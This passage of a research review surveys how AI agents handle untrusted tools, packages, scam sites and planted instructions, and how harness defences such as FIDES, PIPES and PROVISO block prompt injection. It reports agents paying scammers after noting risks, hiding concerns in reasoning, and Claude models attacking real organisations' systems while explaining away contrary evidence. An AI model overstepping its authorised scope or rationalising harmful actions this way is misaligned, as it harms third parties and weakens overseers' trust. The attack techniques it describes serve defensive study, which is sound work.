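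Familiarity also had some effect on which service the model chose. When Blankenstein and colleagues further trained a small Qwen model on text full of references to one provider's service, that service's share of requests rose from 0.6% to 12.8%. A provider can therefore gain from appearing often in training data, even if nothing in that data shows that its service is safe.

Those models are now old, but *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) found similar behaviour in five newer ones. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools. A model sees the name of the server that provides a tool, along with the tool's name, description and input fields. Li and colleagues varied one of these at a time while keeping the tool's function the same.

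The input fields had the largest and most consistent effect. In one comparison, two email tools differed only in whether the address field was called "to" or "recipient_id". The models chose the second tool in 1% to 10% of trials, probably because its field seemed to require an account number. Choosing this way is fairly sensible because the fields help show whether a tool suits the request. When the task was to send an email with a copy to another person and only one tool had a field for that, all five models chose that tool every time.

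Server and tool names often mattered less than a tool's position in the list. When two tools for placing orders differed only in the server's name or the tool's name, all five models chose the first one listed in 92% to 100% of trials. With three tools, server names had a detectable effect in about two-thirds of the comparisons, but it was generally smaller than the effect of the input fields.

These results don't settle whether a provider's identity affects a model's choice of tool. Li and colleagues compared common and unusual wordings of server names, not trusted and untrusted providers. Blankenstein and colleagues used real services and found that shuffling their names had small and erratic effects. That suggests identity matters less than wording or position, at least when the prompt contains no other information about the provider. A direct test would offer the same tool from a verified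 publisher and an unknown one, label each, and present them in both orders.

Blankenstein and colleagues propose reducing the bias by having a second model list the tools able to do the job and a program pick one of them at random. This spreads requests much more evenly among providers, which is fair when their services are equivalent. But if one of five suitable tools is malicious, picking at random gives it a fifth of the requests. A harness that uses this method should remove tools of doubtful provenance before picking one.

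### Why agents don't check

The agents in these experiments had no urgent deadline, so time pressure doesn't explain much about why they installed unsafe software. Ignorance isn't the main problem either. When Bagmar and Saraf casually asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 for a quick security review after it had installed a malicious package, it identified the danger in all 10 runs. Models that had installed versions with published faults could also describe those faults when asked directly.

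The explanation with the best evidence is that nobody told the agents to check. Bagmar and Saraf gave three OpenAI models increasingly specific instructions to examine where packages came from. Without the instructions, the models caught the less visible untrusted registry in none of 15 runs, and with the most specific version they caught it in 14 of 15. (The same models had caught it in 9 of 30 runs in the main experiment, also without instructions, so the real improvement may be smaller.)

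The same instructions did not improve detection of versions with known faults. A different instruction, to check every version against published faults, raised Sonnet's detection from 2 of 10 runs to 10 of 10. Prompting can therefore work very well, but only for dangers the prompt's writer has thought of. Nobody has run the equivalent test for signatures. Shan used one fixed prompt in each harness, so we don't know whether assistants would verify a signature correctly if asked.

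When an agent doesn't check where software comes from, it is hard to tell whether it lacks the habit or only lacked a prompt, since a habit is something it does without being asked. The models have some useful habits, such as correcting misspelled names and distrusting advice in error messages. They may have had few chances to learn others from people. Bagmar and Saraf cite research in which developers judged packages by reputation and seldom read the code. Signed releases are also so uncommon in research software that even a model that learned from experience might stop looking for them.

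Training may also fail to reward checking. If developers score a model on whether the software runs at the end, a check uses up turns without raising the score. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. Blankenstein and colleagues changed how often a model had read about a service but did not change its rewards. Researchers could test this by training two copies of a model on the same installation tasks, penalising only one for installing packages with a wrong signature, and comparing the two on new projects.

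If rewards lead agents to skip origin checks, the agents may be responding sensibly, and even a careful agent can reasonably skip a slow check when harmful packages are rare. That reasoning doesn't justify skipping lookups that take a second or two, such as checking when a package first appeared. A harness can run those before every installation, whether or not the model requests them.

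## When agents notice a danger and go ahead

Most of the coding agents that installed unsafe software never looked for the danger. Other agents notice a problem, sometimes write it down, and go ahead anyway. One agent was booking a rental on a site that required a $150 deposit, paid directly to a private owner. According to the site, the deposit wouldn't count towards the rent. The agent questioned the arrangement and then sent the money.

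### Scam websites

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this case, one of 2,262 runs in which agents tried to carry out ordinary requests on scam websites. Such sites seldom stay online for long, and an agent using a live one could send real money to thieves. The researchers therefore collected 88,009 addresses from victims' reports, official warnings and similar sources, recovered the pages they could, and rebuilt 363 of the sites on their own machines. The rebuilt sites cover 26 languages and include fake shops, investment schemes, job offers and rental listings.

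In many frauds the victim learns the truth only after paying, and no agent could fairly be expected to spot those. Every rebuilt site therefore shows a sign of the fraud before the last step. About half of the original pages already contained at least part of that sign. Wu and colleagues added it to the rest, based on documented cases of the same fraud. They also rebuilt 53 honest sites for comparison.

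The agents received a normal request, such as buying an online course, and nobody mentioned fraud. An agent counted as having fallen for a scam if it took the final step, usually a payment, whatever it told the user afterwards. In a separate experiment, Wu and colleagues asked the same models to explore each site and say whether it was legitimate or a scam.

| Model | Fell for the scam | Stopped and warned the user | Recognised the scam when asked | Called an honest site a scam when asked |
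|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 98% | 6% |

Overall, the models identified 97% of the scam sites when asked directly, but stopped and reported a problem in only 75% of the runs when given a task. They even identified 95% of the sites they had fallen for. Most of the six models are their makers' cheaper, faster versions, so stronger ones may do better.

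Wu and colleagues warn that the two experiments used different instructions, so the gap doesn't establish that an agent had recognised the same danger when it went ahead. Mentioning scams in the question also makes models more suspicious. On average, the models called about 4% of the honest sites scams, and they were about 23 times as likely to call a site a scam if it was one. If one site in 1,000 is a scam, a site they call a scam still has only about a 2% chance of being one.

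The models' reasons were often vague too. On a sample of 80 scam sites, the models nearly always pointed to signs such as fake reviews or seals, but they explained how the fraud worked on only a third to a half of the sites. Of the 1,700 runs in which an agent stopped and warned the user, 817 ended before the decisive evidence was on the screen. For an agent in a hurry, a bad first impression may be a good reason to stop if it causes few false alarms. It caused few here, since the agents finished nearly all the tasks on honest sites. But some of the fake trust signals appeared only on the scam sites, which may have made scam and honest sites easier to tell apart than they are on the open web.

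Individual runs provide better evidence that agents notice a danger and go ahead. In 220 (45%) of the 492 runs where an agent fell for a scam, it mentioned a specific risk on that site before taking the final step. In 164 of those 220 runs, the concern appeared in the model's reasoning but not in the short comments it wrote alongside its actions, so a supervisor who read only the comments would have missed it.

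### Money, passwords and a one-sentence warning

The agents were far more careful with secrets than with money. They went ahead in 28% of the scams that asked for a payment and 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. After raising a concern, they still continued in 328 of 1,433 runs involving payments, but in only 3 of 360 involving secrets. When the user's request included a password or a recovery phrase, no agent submitted it.

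Models' training data probably contains many more warnings about typing passwords into strange websites than about accepting bad terms of sale. That would explain the difference, but nobody has tested it.

Some of the payments made no sense even if the site was legitimate. A Russian site required 200 roubles to release a bonus of 100. The agent repeated both figures and paid, which would have left the user 100 roubles poorer even if the bonus had arrived. An agent can reject that deal by comparing what the user pays with what the user gets, without estimating the probability of fraud.

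The agents made little use of clues about a site's origin. Hiding the web address raised the share of scams they fell for by only 2 percentage points, and just 3.2% of the replies that called a site suspicious relied on the address alone. This is partly because the study's design gave every site a warning sign that agents could find without looking at the address. Scam sites with a plausible address under their own brand name had more than twice the odds of success of other scam sites. A fake shop with an invented name has no mismatch between brand and address for the agent to notice.

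A quick search might have helped with such shops. Wu and colleagues told two of the models that they could consult other websites, including a search engine and services that check whether a site is trustworthy. Neither did so in any of 100 runs.

Adding one sentence to the request helped most. It warned that a site might be fraudulent and asked the agent to check before paying or giving out information. When Wu and colleagues retested three models with this warning, the share of scams the models fell for dropped by 24 percentage points, and the share they detected rose by 25 points. On tasks involving payments, the share they fell for dropped from 34% to 2%.

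The warning also made the models less willing to finish honest tasks. They had completed all 159 without it and completed 154 with it, a loss of about 3 percentage points. Whether that is a good trade depends on the base rate. If one site in 1,000 is a scam, then over 100,000 tasks the warning would prevent about 24 frauds and stop about 3,100 honest purchases, or about 130 for each fraud. If one site in 100 is a scam, the figure is about 13. A user can often complete a stopped purchase in a minute or two, so even 130 may be acceptable when a fraud would cost hundreds of dollars. (Only five failures lie behind the estimate of the cost, so it is very rough.)

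Telling the agents that their payments were real and irreversible reduced the share of scams they fell for by only 1 percentage point. In 77 runs, an agent detected a scam it had fallen for without being told this, but in 61 runs the reverse happened, so the changes look mostly like chance. An agent that weighed the loss would have become more careful, because a larger loss justifies acting on weaker signs of danger. Either the agents had already assumed that the money was real, or they weren't weighing the loss at all.

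### Two other tests of the same gap

An earlier study found a much larger gap, partly because of how it chose its cases. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, ran agents on simulated tasks and kept 328 runs in which an agent had done something risky. They then used each run to test nine models in three ways:

- The model read a short general description, for example that a user's disk was nearly full and the agent had deleted files without verifying their importance. It then said whether the action was risky.
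- The model read the log of the whole run and answered the same question.
- The model took over the run just before the risky action and carried on with the task.

The models passed the first test more than 98% of the time, the second 78% and the third only 13%.

The first result is unsurprising because the words "without verifying their importance" practically reveal the answer. All 328 cases were risky, so a model that called everything risky would have passed the first two tests every time. The third test used only situations in which agents had already gone wrong, and a model passed only with the highest possible safety score, so the 13% figure is weak evidence about ordinary work. The models were also much older than those in ScamWorld.

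The third test was harder than the second because a model in the middle of a task had to foresee the risky action, whereas the log already contained it. But the models clearly had useful knowledge that they didn't apply. When Tang and colleagues gave a second copy of the same model a general description of the situation and had it review each proposed action, GPT-4o's pass rate on the third test rose from 9% to 72%. Adding safety advice to GPT-4o's instructions had raised the rate to 54%.

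The password manager company 1Password tested eight newer models on office work with a benchmark called SCAM. Meller (2026), in *1Password's new benchmark teaches AI agents how not to get scammed*, describes 30 scenarios in which an agent has an inbox, a browser and a store of passwords. The simulated user asks for something ordinary, such as opening a colleague's shared document, and the agent encounters a danger while doing it. A model scores higher if it warns the user and refuses than if it warns the user and then complies.

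In one scenario, the link to the document leads to a login page whose address imitates the company's own. Claude Opus 4.6, the best of the eight models, followed the link, fetched the user's real password and submitted it. It then correctly pointed out that the address was a lookalike and the page might be an attempt to steal the password. This warning came too late, as did those of coding agents that named a bad package after installing it.

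Meller then gave the models 1,200 words of general security advice that didn't mention any of the scenarios. One rule was to work out who controls a web address before opening it. With this advice, Opus 4.6 flagged the link while it was still summarising the inbox, and all eight models got full marks on the scenario. In a harder scenario, an email of meeting notes had database passwords buried in the text. Every model forwarded the notes without comment in every run until it was given the advice, after which six of the eight reliably refused.

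| Test | When asked about the danger | When doing the task | With safety advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScamWorld, six models | 97% of scams identified | Stopped and warned in 75% of runs | 25 points more detected, on three models |
| Tang and colleagues, nine models | Over 98% from a description, 78% from a log | 13% fully safe | 17% to 69% fully safe, depending on the model |
| SCAM, eight models | Not measured | Average scores of 35% to 92% | Average scores of 95% to 99% |

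The percentages measure different things, so they can't be compared across rows. SCAM doesn't measure the gap directly, since Meller cites earlier research for the claim that models recognise phishing when asked. 1Password sells a password manager, so it has an interest in the subject. Its post also gives two sets of totals for the most serious mistakes, a fall from 65 to 2 and a fall from 287 to 10, apparently because they cover different models and runs. More importantly, Meller doesn't report how often the advice made models refuse harmless requests. A model that treated everything as suspicious might also score close to 100%.

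SCAM and ScamWorld seem to report conflicting results on passwords, which the ScamWorld agents almost never gave away. The models in ScamWorld are newer, and their makers may have trained them against this mistake. The difference may also come from how the agents reached the login page. In SCAM, the page appeared when the agent tried to open a document that a colleague had apparently shared, so typing the password looked like one more routine step. Testing the same models in both settings would show which explanation is right.

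### Suppliers an agent deals with repeatedly

A customer usually deals with a scam website only once, but the importer's agent orders from the same firms repeatedly, so it can learn from their conduct. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test of this kind by the company Andon Labs, in which an agent runs a simulated vending-machine business for a year. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate prices and keep the machine stocked, and some of the suppliers try to exploit it. Each model's score is the average amount of money it ends up with over five runs.

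These suppliers have fooled some models much more easily than others. Andon Labs found that GPT-5.1 trusted its suppliers too much, according to Futurism. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 sent fraudulent wholesalers about thirty times as much money as its predecessor, Opus 4.7. In one run, Opus 4.8 paid over $9,000 for a "membership". It also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated. Andon Labs doesn't give the totals behind the thirty-fold difference, so a few disastrous runs may account for much of it.

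Yet Opus 4.8 behaved more honestly than its predecessors. Andon Labs found none of the lying to customers or competitors that it had seen in other recent Claude models, although Opus 4.8 still fixed prices. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) also reports that the model improved on most measures of its own conduct. But Opus 4.8 was somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 in several settings where it worked as an agent, including against instructions hidden in outside text, so an honest agent isn't necessarily good at spotting dishonesty in others.

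Andon Labs suspects that Opus 4.8's poor results came partly from forgetting. When the text of a long run exceeds what a model can take in, the harness replaces the older part with a summary. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as much reasoning as Opus 4.7 and needed more than twice as many summaries. It did much better at a lower setting, though still worse than Opus 4.7. Andon Labs proposed this explanation for the overall results and didn't test whether it explains the payments to fraudsters. Another possible explanation is that Anthropic had left out a part of the training that covered business skills and dealing with hostile agents.

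An agent could lose useful evidence about a wholesaler by forgetting its past deliveries. Suppose one in five new wholesalers is dishonest, and that honest wholesalers deliver 95% of orders while dishonest ones deliver 30%. One successful delivery lowers the probability that a wholesaler is dishonest from 20% to about 7%, and three lower it to under 1%. If the agent then loses its record of those deliveries, it has to start again at 20%.

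Deliveries are better evidence than a professional website because they cost the supplier something. But a patient fraudster can deliver every small order and disappear with the first large payment. If every dishonest wholesaler did that, three small deliveries would raise the probability only slightly, to about 23%. The agent should therefore give a record of small orders little weight before placing a large one.

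The agent also needs to keep its record somewhere safer than its own summaries. Anthropic thought Claudius, an agent that runs a real shop, had probably struggled at first because it lacked proper tools, so it gave Claudius a system for tracking suppliers, deliveries and orders.

### Evidence that a model explained away

A model may have all the evidence in front of it and still misread it. Anthropic examined several such cases in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). It had given Claude models exercises in attacking fictional companies and told them they had no internet access. But a configuration mistake had left them connected, and some of the systems they reached belonged to real organisations. The models had to work out from what they saw whether those systems were part of the exercise.

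The agents had good reason to expect a simulation at first, because the people who set the task had said it was one and are normally right. But Claude Mythos 5 kept believing this as the evidence against it grew. When it found many real websites, it concluded that the simulation was very elaborate.

Anthropic later showed each result the model had received to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the rest of the run. The copies classified 79% of the results as probably coming from real systems. During the exercise, the model's reasoning had clearly treated only 1% as signs of the real internet. It described 72% as part of the simulation and did not indicate whether the other 27% were real or simulated.

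Some of this difference may be justified. The copies hadn't read that there was no internet access, so by Bayes' rule they should have been more willing to call a result real. They also answered a direct question, while the original model had to raise the matter itself, which is the same problem as in ScamWorld. An internal research model that did investigate the question makes a fairer comparison. It treated 31% of the evidence from its investigation as signs of a real system, while a separate copy treated 66% that way. The research model then concluded that it was inside a replica of the entire internet.

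The replica idea is weak because it fits any evidence. Suppose a model starts out 98% sure that it is in an ordinary simulation with a few fake websites, and gives a 1% chance each to a perfect replica of the internet and to a mistaken connection to the real one. Thousands of working websites rule out the ordinary simulation. Those websites are equally likely under the other two possibilities, so each now has a probability of 50%. The model can't transfer its early confidence in the ordinary simulation to the replica. A 50% chance of harming strangers is far too high for the model to continue.

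Mythos 5 also seems to have adjusted its estimates to suit what it was doing. At one point Anthropic paused a copy of the run and asked how likely it was that the target was real, and the model said 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead at 5%, the model called the figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%. In cases where the model admitted some possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it took the admission back 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back 7% of the time. An agent should form its estimate first and use it to decide whether to act.

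Anthropic's judgement of these cases became harsher. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, reasoning that the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed. It now attributes the behaviour to recklessness in pursuing a task and to biased reasoning, in which the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 knew its reasoning was misleading, although tools for reading a model's internal activity gave weak hints that it had more doubts than it expressed.

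Anthropic assessed its own models, and the independent research organisation METR has agreed to investigate separately. The behaviour has also become less common. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about that improvement because the newer models took such actions only after stating that the setting was simulated, which this time was true.

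### Why they go ahead

An agent that notices a danger may go ahead because it underestimates the probability of harm, because it thinks the user has authorised the action, or because it is so focused on the task that it doesn't use what it knows. The ScamWorld agents had neither the deadlines nor the blocked options used in the pressure experiments described earlier.

A low estimated probability of danger explains some of the behaviour at best. Anthropic edited the Mythos 5 run just before the model committed to a harmful plan, adding evidence that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model said the system might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model still took actions outside the exercise about 45% of the time, the same as before. Only telling it outright that the system was on the public internet made it abandon its original route in every replay. Nobody has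 run a comparable experiment on payments, because Wu and colleagues didn't ask the agents for probabilities during the tasks.

The case of Claude Opus 4.7 gives the strongest support for the explanation that agents go ahead because they think they are authorised. The model recognised that it had reached a real company's system. When Anthropic paused the run and asked whether it had permission, it answered yes 75% of the time. Anthropic then replayed the run with different clues. With no added clues, the model continued to access the system in about 69% of replays. A record showing that the company was years old made almost no difference, at 67%. A notice on the system that access was forbidden cut the rate to 23%, and an explicit ban from the operator cut it to zero. Opus 4.7 misjudged whether it had permission, and more evidence about what the system was didn't correct that.

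In 317 of the 354 ScamWorld runs where an agent went ahead despite a concern, it gave the user's request as its reason. Some agents treated a spending limit as approval of any fee below it. But in 1,230 of the 1,700 runs where an agent stopped, it said that the same kind of request did not cover the website's terms. On 105 tasks, different models named the same main concern and made opposite decisions. The reasons they gave may have been excuses for a choice already made, and an explicit budget in the request was not clearly linked to going ahead. The password results are also hard to explain if agents went ahead because they thought the request authorised it. A user who puts a password in the request has surely authorised the agent to use it, yet no agent did.

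Reminders lose their effect as an agent keeps working, which fits the explanation that it is absorbed in the task. Anthropic inserted a message into the Mythos 5 run saying that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when it read the message immediately before acting, 55% when one step came in between, and 40% when three steps did. It never stopped without the message. The message contained the same information each time, so neither authority nor probability explains why its effect weakened. Anthropic calls this momentum and found the same pattern in the other two cases it studied closely.

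The one-sentence warning in ScamWorld worked whether or not the agent had already noticed a risk. With the warning added, agents detected the scam in 130 of the 132 runs where they had previously named a risk and gone ahead, and in 146 of the 155 where they had named none. Unfortunately, these results don't show why the warning worked. It could have helped by drawing attention to the danger, by suggesting that scams are fairly common, or by telling the agent that the user wants a check before any payment.

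Researchers could separate these effects with three different sentences: an instruction to restate the payment terms, the share of such sites that are scams, and a statement that the user hasn't approved any fee missing from the request. If the last worked much better than the others on payments, authorisation would be the main problem.

Developers don't have to wait for that experiment. Wu and colleagues suggest that an agent should check the important terms of a transaction before taking the final action. For the importer, this would mean comparing the payee, the amount and any new conditions with what the manager asked for. The results on fading reminders suggest making this check immediately before the payment, because an instruction given at the start of a long task may have little effect by then.

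## Enforcing source rules outside the model's judgement

An agent told to check payments may no longer be following that instruction when it makes one. The harness can instead run the check itself, at the same point every time, regardless of what the model is attending to. This takes more work than telling the model where its information came from, so developers first need to know whether telling it is enough.

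### Whether labels are enough

Liao and colleagues tested this on 450 tasks in which a model chooses an agent's next action. They added a claim to each task and changed only the line that labelled its source trusted or untrusted. Changing the label altered the action in 5.4% of cases when the claim competed with the right action, for example by naming a different recipient, and in 1.7% of cases when the claim supported the right action.

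The models mostly used the labels well. When the label on a competing claim changed from trusted to untrusted, 4.0% of the actions went from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. But untrusted claims still had some influence. The models made errors in 6.7% of cases without a competing claim and in 9.5% with an untrusted one. An untrusted competing claim reduced the models' measured preference for the right action about half as much as a trusted one did.

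A correct action can hide this influence. In one task, the user had authorised two bags for a flight, but an out-of-date preference was for four. Qwen3-4B chose two. When the researchers deleted the user's authorisation, it chose four, although the old preference had no authority over the number of bags.

Stating in the prompt which sources had authority cut the error rate on tasks with untrusted competing claims from 14.9% to 9.5%. Most of that gain came from one of the five models, and another didn't improve. The error rate also fell when the competing claims were trusted, so the rule may have made the models more careful in general. All five were open-weight models from 2025 or earlier, and the source labels were plain words in the prompt. The tasks were designed to contain conflicting information, so these error rates don't apply to ordinary work.

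*Ask, Forget, Repair* (Motwani, 2026) tested six current models as office assistants that kept memories over 60 simulated sessions. Some of the documents they read contained planted details or instructions, and later requests depended on the same subjects. In one version, the software labelled each memory with its source and showed the label to the model. In another, it also enforced the labels, so an untrusted memory couldn't lead to a payment or a disclosure until the user confirmed it.

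| Model | Planted items that caused a wrong action, no labels | Labels shown | Labels enforced | Requests finished without asking the user, labels shown | Labels enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 93% | 67% | 5% | 93% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 43% | 0% | 0% | 75% | 86% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 41% | 1% | 0% | 82% | 86% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 28% | 15% | 0% | 90% | 86% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 23% | 0% | 0% | 70% | 86% |
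| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 2% | 1% | 0% | 75% | 86% |

(The last two columns come from runs with nothing planted.)

Labels alone were nearly enough for four of the models. When both a trusted and an untrusted memory were available and a model used one of them, it always chose the trusted one. When only an untrusted memory was available, Sonnet, Gemini and Haiku never paid or disclosed anything based on it, but Llama did in 347 of 349 cases.

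Under enforcement, every model needed one exchange with the user for each outside fact, which came to 14% of requests. The software then stored the fact as the user's own statement. The careful models asked more often when the labels were shown but not enforced, because that version of the software merged the user's answers with older untrusted notes and marked the result untrusted. Keeping trusted and untrusted memory separate would fix this.

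The attacks that still succeeded on Llama all did so because the simulated user wrongly approved a confirmation request. When the share of bad requests this user approved rose from one in ten to half, the attack success rate on Llama rose from 5% to 15%. The simulated user also always knew the right answer when asked, but a real user might open the same email and read the false account number back to the agent.

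### Labels that travel with the data

A label is useful only if an attacker can't write it. *The Envelope Layer* (2026) compares a written claim of origin to an email header, which a sender can forge, and notes that the claim is part of the content and proves nothing about it. The harness therefore has to assign the label based on something the sender doesn't control.

FIDES is a system of this kind. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced its release in the company's toolkit for building agents, where it is still experimental. It works in four steps, which Microsoft sets out in its documentation:

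1. The harness attaches two labels to each piece of content that a tool returns. One records whether the source is trusted, and the other records how confidential the content is.
2. When the agent combines several pieces of content, the harness gives the result the strictest of their labels. After the agent has read one untrusted email, everything it does in that run counts as influenced by untrusted text.
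3. Before each tool call, a program compares the current labels with what the tool accepts. For example, a payment tool may accept only trusted content, and a tool that posts comments in public may accept only public content.
4. If the labels don't fit, the program blocks the call or asks a person to approve it.

The model doesn't control the last two steps, so an attacker gains nothing by persuading it. But the rule is crude. If the importer's payment tool accepted only trusted content, it would stop working as soon as the agent read even a genuine invoice.

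FIDES can avoid this by hiding untrusted text from the main model. The harness stores the invoice and gives the main model only a reference to it. A separate model with no tools reads the invoice and extracts the amount, and the main model can pass the amount on without seeing it. In the original design, a developer can also set different rules for different parts of an action. The importer could accept the amount from the invoice but accept the account only from the supplier register, which is how the company already divides authority between them.

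*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) tested that design with GPT-4o, now an old model, on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. An ordinary agent carried out 152 planted instructions, but it carried out none when the rules were enforced. However, the researchers had marked as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks used. The result shows that the rules work when the labels are right, but a developer who doesn't know where attacks will come from may choose worse labels.

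The rules also stopped a lot of honest work. This table gives the share of tasks that the agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Type of task | No rules | Rules | Rules with untrusted text hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Messaging | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Some of these failures were GPT-4o's mistakes in handling the references, and o1, a stronger model of the time, raised the figure for travel tasks with hidden text from 41% to 68%. Other failures were by design, because many of the banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent. A better model won't fix those failures.

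Obeying the rules doesn't make an action sensible. In one test, the user asked the agent, GPT-4o, to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had hidden the transaction descriptions, so GPT-4o judged one suspicious by its large amount alone and changed the password. This broke no rule, because the amounts came from a trusted source.

FIDES needs a developer to label every data source and state what each tool accepts. Microsoft's version treats the output of an unlabelled tool as untrusted, so a forgotten label is more likely to cause a refusal than a theft. Comparing labels takes almost no time, but hiding text adds a call to a second model. If a thief changes an account number in the supplier register, FIDES will approve the payment because the register is still labelled as trusted.

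### Checking where a payee came from

A rule can also check a single value's history. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied such a rule to recorded AgentDojo banking runs. The rule flagged any transfer to a payee who hadn't appeared earlier in the account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, it cut the share of harmless runs flagged from 44% to 24%, while the share of successful attacks flagged fell only from 79% to 70%. The likelihood ratio of a flag therefore rose from 1.8 to 2.9, which is still weak evidence of an attack. The false-alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs, but false alarms also fell across a much larger set of runs by other models.

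When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line of text that resembled an entry in the account data, the rule accepted the attacker's account in 94% of the runs it had previously flagged. A similar rule for email recipients failed in 99%. Both rules accepted anything in the right format. The researchers then changed them to accept a value only if it was returned by a lookup the agent itself had made. After that, none of the planted lines worked, and the rules caught as many attacks as before with no extra false alarms. An attacker who controls the system that answers the lookup can still defeat them.

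Tracing a value is also harder when the agent has reworded it. *AGATE* (2026), a defence that tracks both permission and origin, identifies reworded values and legitimate reuse of outside content as the main difficulties for checks that match text.

### Checks before installation

Coding agents rarely examine where their packages come from, but a program can check for them. Bagmar and Saraf wrote a program of about 400 lines that intercepts each install command before it runs. It blocks the command if it finds a name that nearly matches a well-known package, a package that is very new or missing from the registry, an untrusted registry (including one named only inside a project's files), or a version with published faults.

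The program caught 10 of the 11 kinds of problem it was designed for. It missed the error message that recommended a package, because the package was real and only the source of the advice was suspicious. The agents had all spotted that one but missed the versions with published faults, which the program caught. A company that used both would catch all 11, at least in these scenarios.

The name and source checks raised few false alarms, flagging 5 of the 1,000 most downloaded Python packages, all with names close to another package's. The program needs a list of trusted registries and a few quick lookups. It covers only commands that name a package, so other ways of installing software get past it. It would probably also have let the malicious TanStack releases through until somebody reported them, since they had the right name and came from the right registry.

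Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, apply a different rule, under which an agent may use only the latest version of a package. Agents often recall an old version from their training data, and old versions may have faults that the latest one fixes. Without the rule, Claude Opus 5.5 chose an outdated version in 29% of runs and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 39%. With it, the agents ended up with the latest version in 93% and 96% of the runs where they had first chosen an outdated one.

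The rule also blocks older versions that an agent has chosen on purpose, for example to work with an older programming language. A greater danger is that the latest version may be malicious. During the TanStack attack, this rule would have rejected the safe older release and recommended the attackers' release. Requiring a version to be a few days old would have blocked the attackers' release and allowed the safe one, but it would also delay urgent fixes. Developers have to decide which danger is more common, and the program will apply that decision even in cases where it is wrong.

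The agents also needed to know where the rule's own messages came from. In 11 runs, DeepSeek suspected that the message recommending a newer version was an attack, partly because its harness didn't identify the author. Opus, whose harness includes an instruction to treat messages from such checks as coming from the user, did not suspect an attack.

### Screening outside text by what it should contain

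PIPES, the system behind the noodle example, screens a tool's response before the agent reads it. A separate language model applies two tests to each part of the response. The expectation test checks whether the part contains the kind of information it should, and the hierarchy test checks whether it contradicts a more trusted source. The restaurant's tags fail both, because tags should describe food and the rating in them contradicts the platform's own. PIPES then removes the tags and leaves the rest of the listing.

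An email may contain almost anything, so PIPES infers the expected content from what the agent was doing. If the agent opened the inbox to find a login code from GitHub, the email should contain a login code and come from GitHub.

Kariyappa and colleagues tested PIPES against an automated attacker that had ten attempts at each case and could read the defence's reasoning after each failure. PIPES cut the average share of successful attacks from 84.7% to 2.3% with Gemma 4 as the agent, and from 21.6% to 1.1% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Gemma succeeded on 92.5% of harmless tasks with PIPES and 90.6% without it, but most of that difference comes from two extra tasks. The attacker ran on the same mid-sized model as the defence, so a stronger attacker might do better.

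For comparison, the researchers had a model review each of Gemma's actions just before it happened. The reviewing model let through 29% to 50% of the attacks on the three sets of ordering and booking tasks. If the reviewing model accepts the false rating as true, it has no reason to reject the order, so screening has to happen before the agent assesses the situation.

PIPES needs descriptions of what each field should contain, who controls it and which sources outrank others. Kariyappa and colleagues hope tool makers will publish these descriptions, but they had to write their own for their tests. Screening also adds a model call for every response.

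A plausible falsehood from the expected source can still get through. The freight clerk's new account number would pass the expectation test, because invoices normally contain account numbers. It would fail the hierarchy test only if PIPES could compare it with the supplier register. A new supplier's account number would pass both tests, because the register would have no entry to compare it with. Kariyappa and colleagues didn't test what happens when someone has broken into a trusted source.

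### Choosing between two actions

The defences so far can block an action or remove some text, but they don't suggest what to do instead. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) chooses between the agent's proposed action and an alternative. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains a line directing the payment to account C, and the agent proposes to pay C.

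1. PROVISO sorts the text by source. The user's request is trusted, and the invoice is external.
2. It takes the proposed payment to C and an alternative, which here is a payment to B. In other settings the alternative is to refuse.
3. A small neural network compares both actions with the trusted and external text. The invoice may supply the amount. The recipient has to come from the user, and account C appears only in the invoice.
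4. The network estimates the value of each action, and the harness carries out the better one. It pays B, so the attack fails and the bill still gets paid.

PROVISO's network has to learn the rule about recipients from past cases that record how each action turned out. This makes PROVISO more flexible than a fixed rule, but it can't guarantee the same result every time.

On AgentDojo, with Gemma 4 as the agent, attackers achieved their goal in 0.28% of runs. The agent completed 85% of its tasks under attack and 88% without an attack. In a separate test on agent skills, PROVISO caught 83% of the malicious ones and flagged 1% of the harmless ones. Language-model scanners caught nearly all the malicious skills but flagged 8% to 14% of the harmless ones. If 0.16% of skills are malicious, as in the careful marketplace count, about 12% of the skills PROVISO flagged would be malicious, compared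 with about 2% for the best of those scanners.

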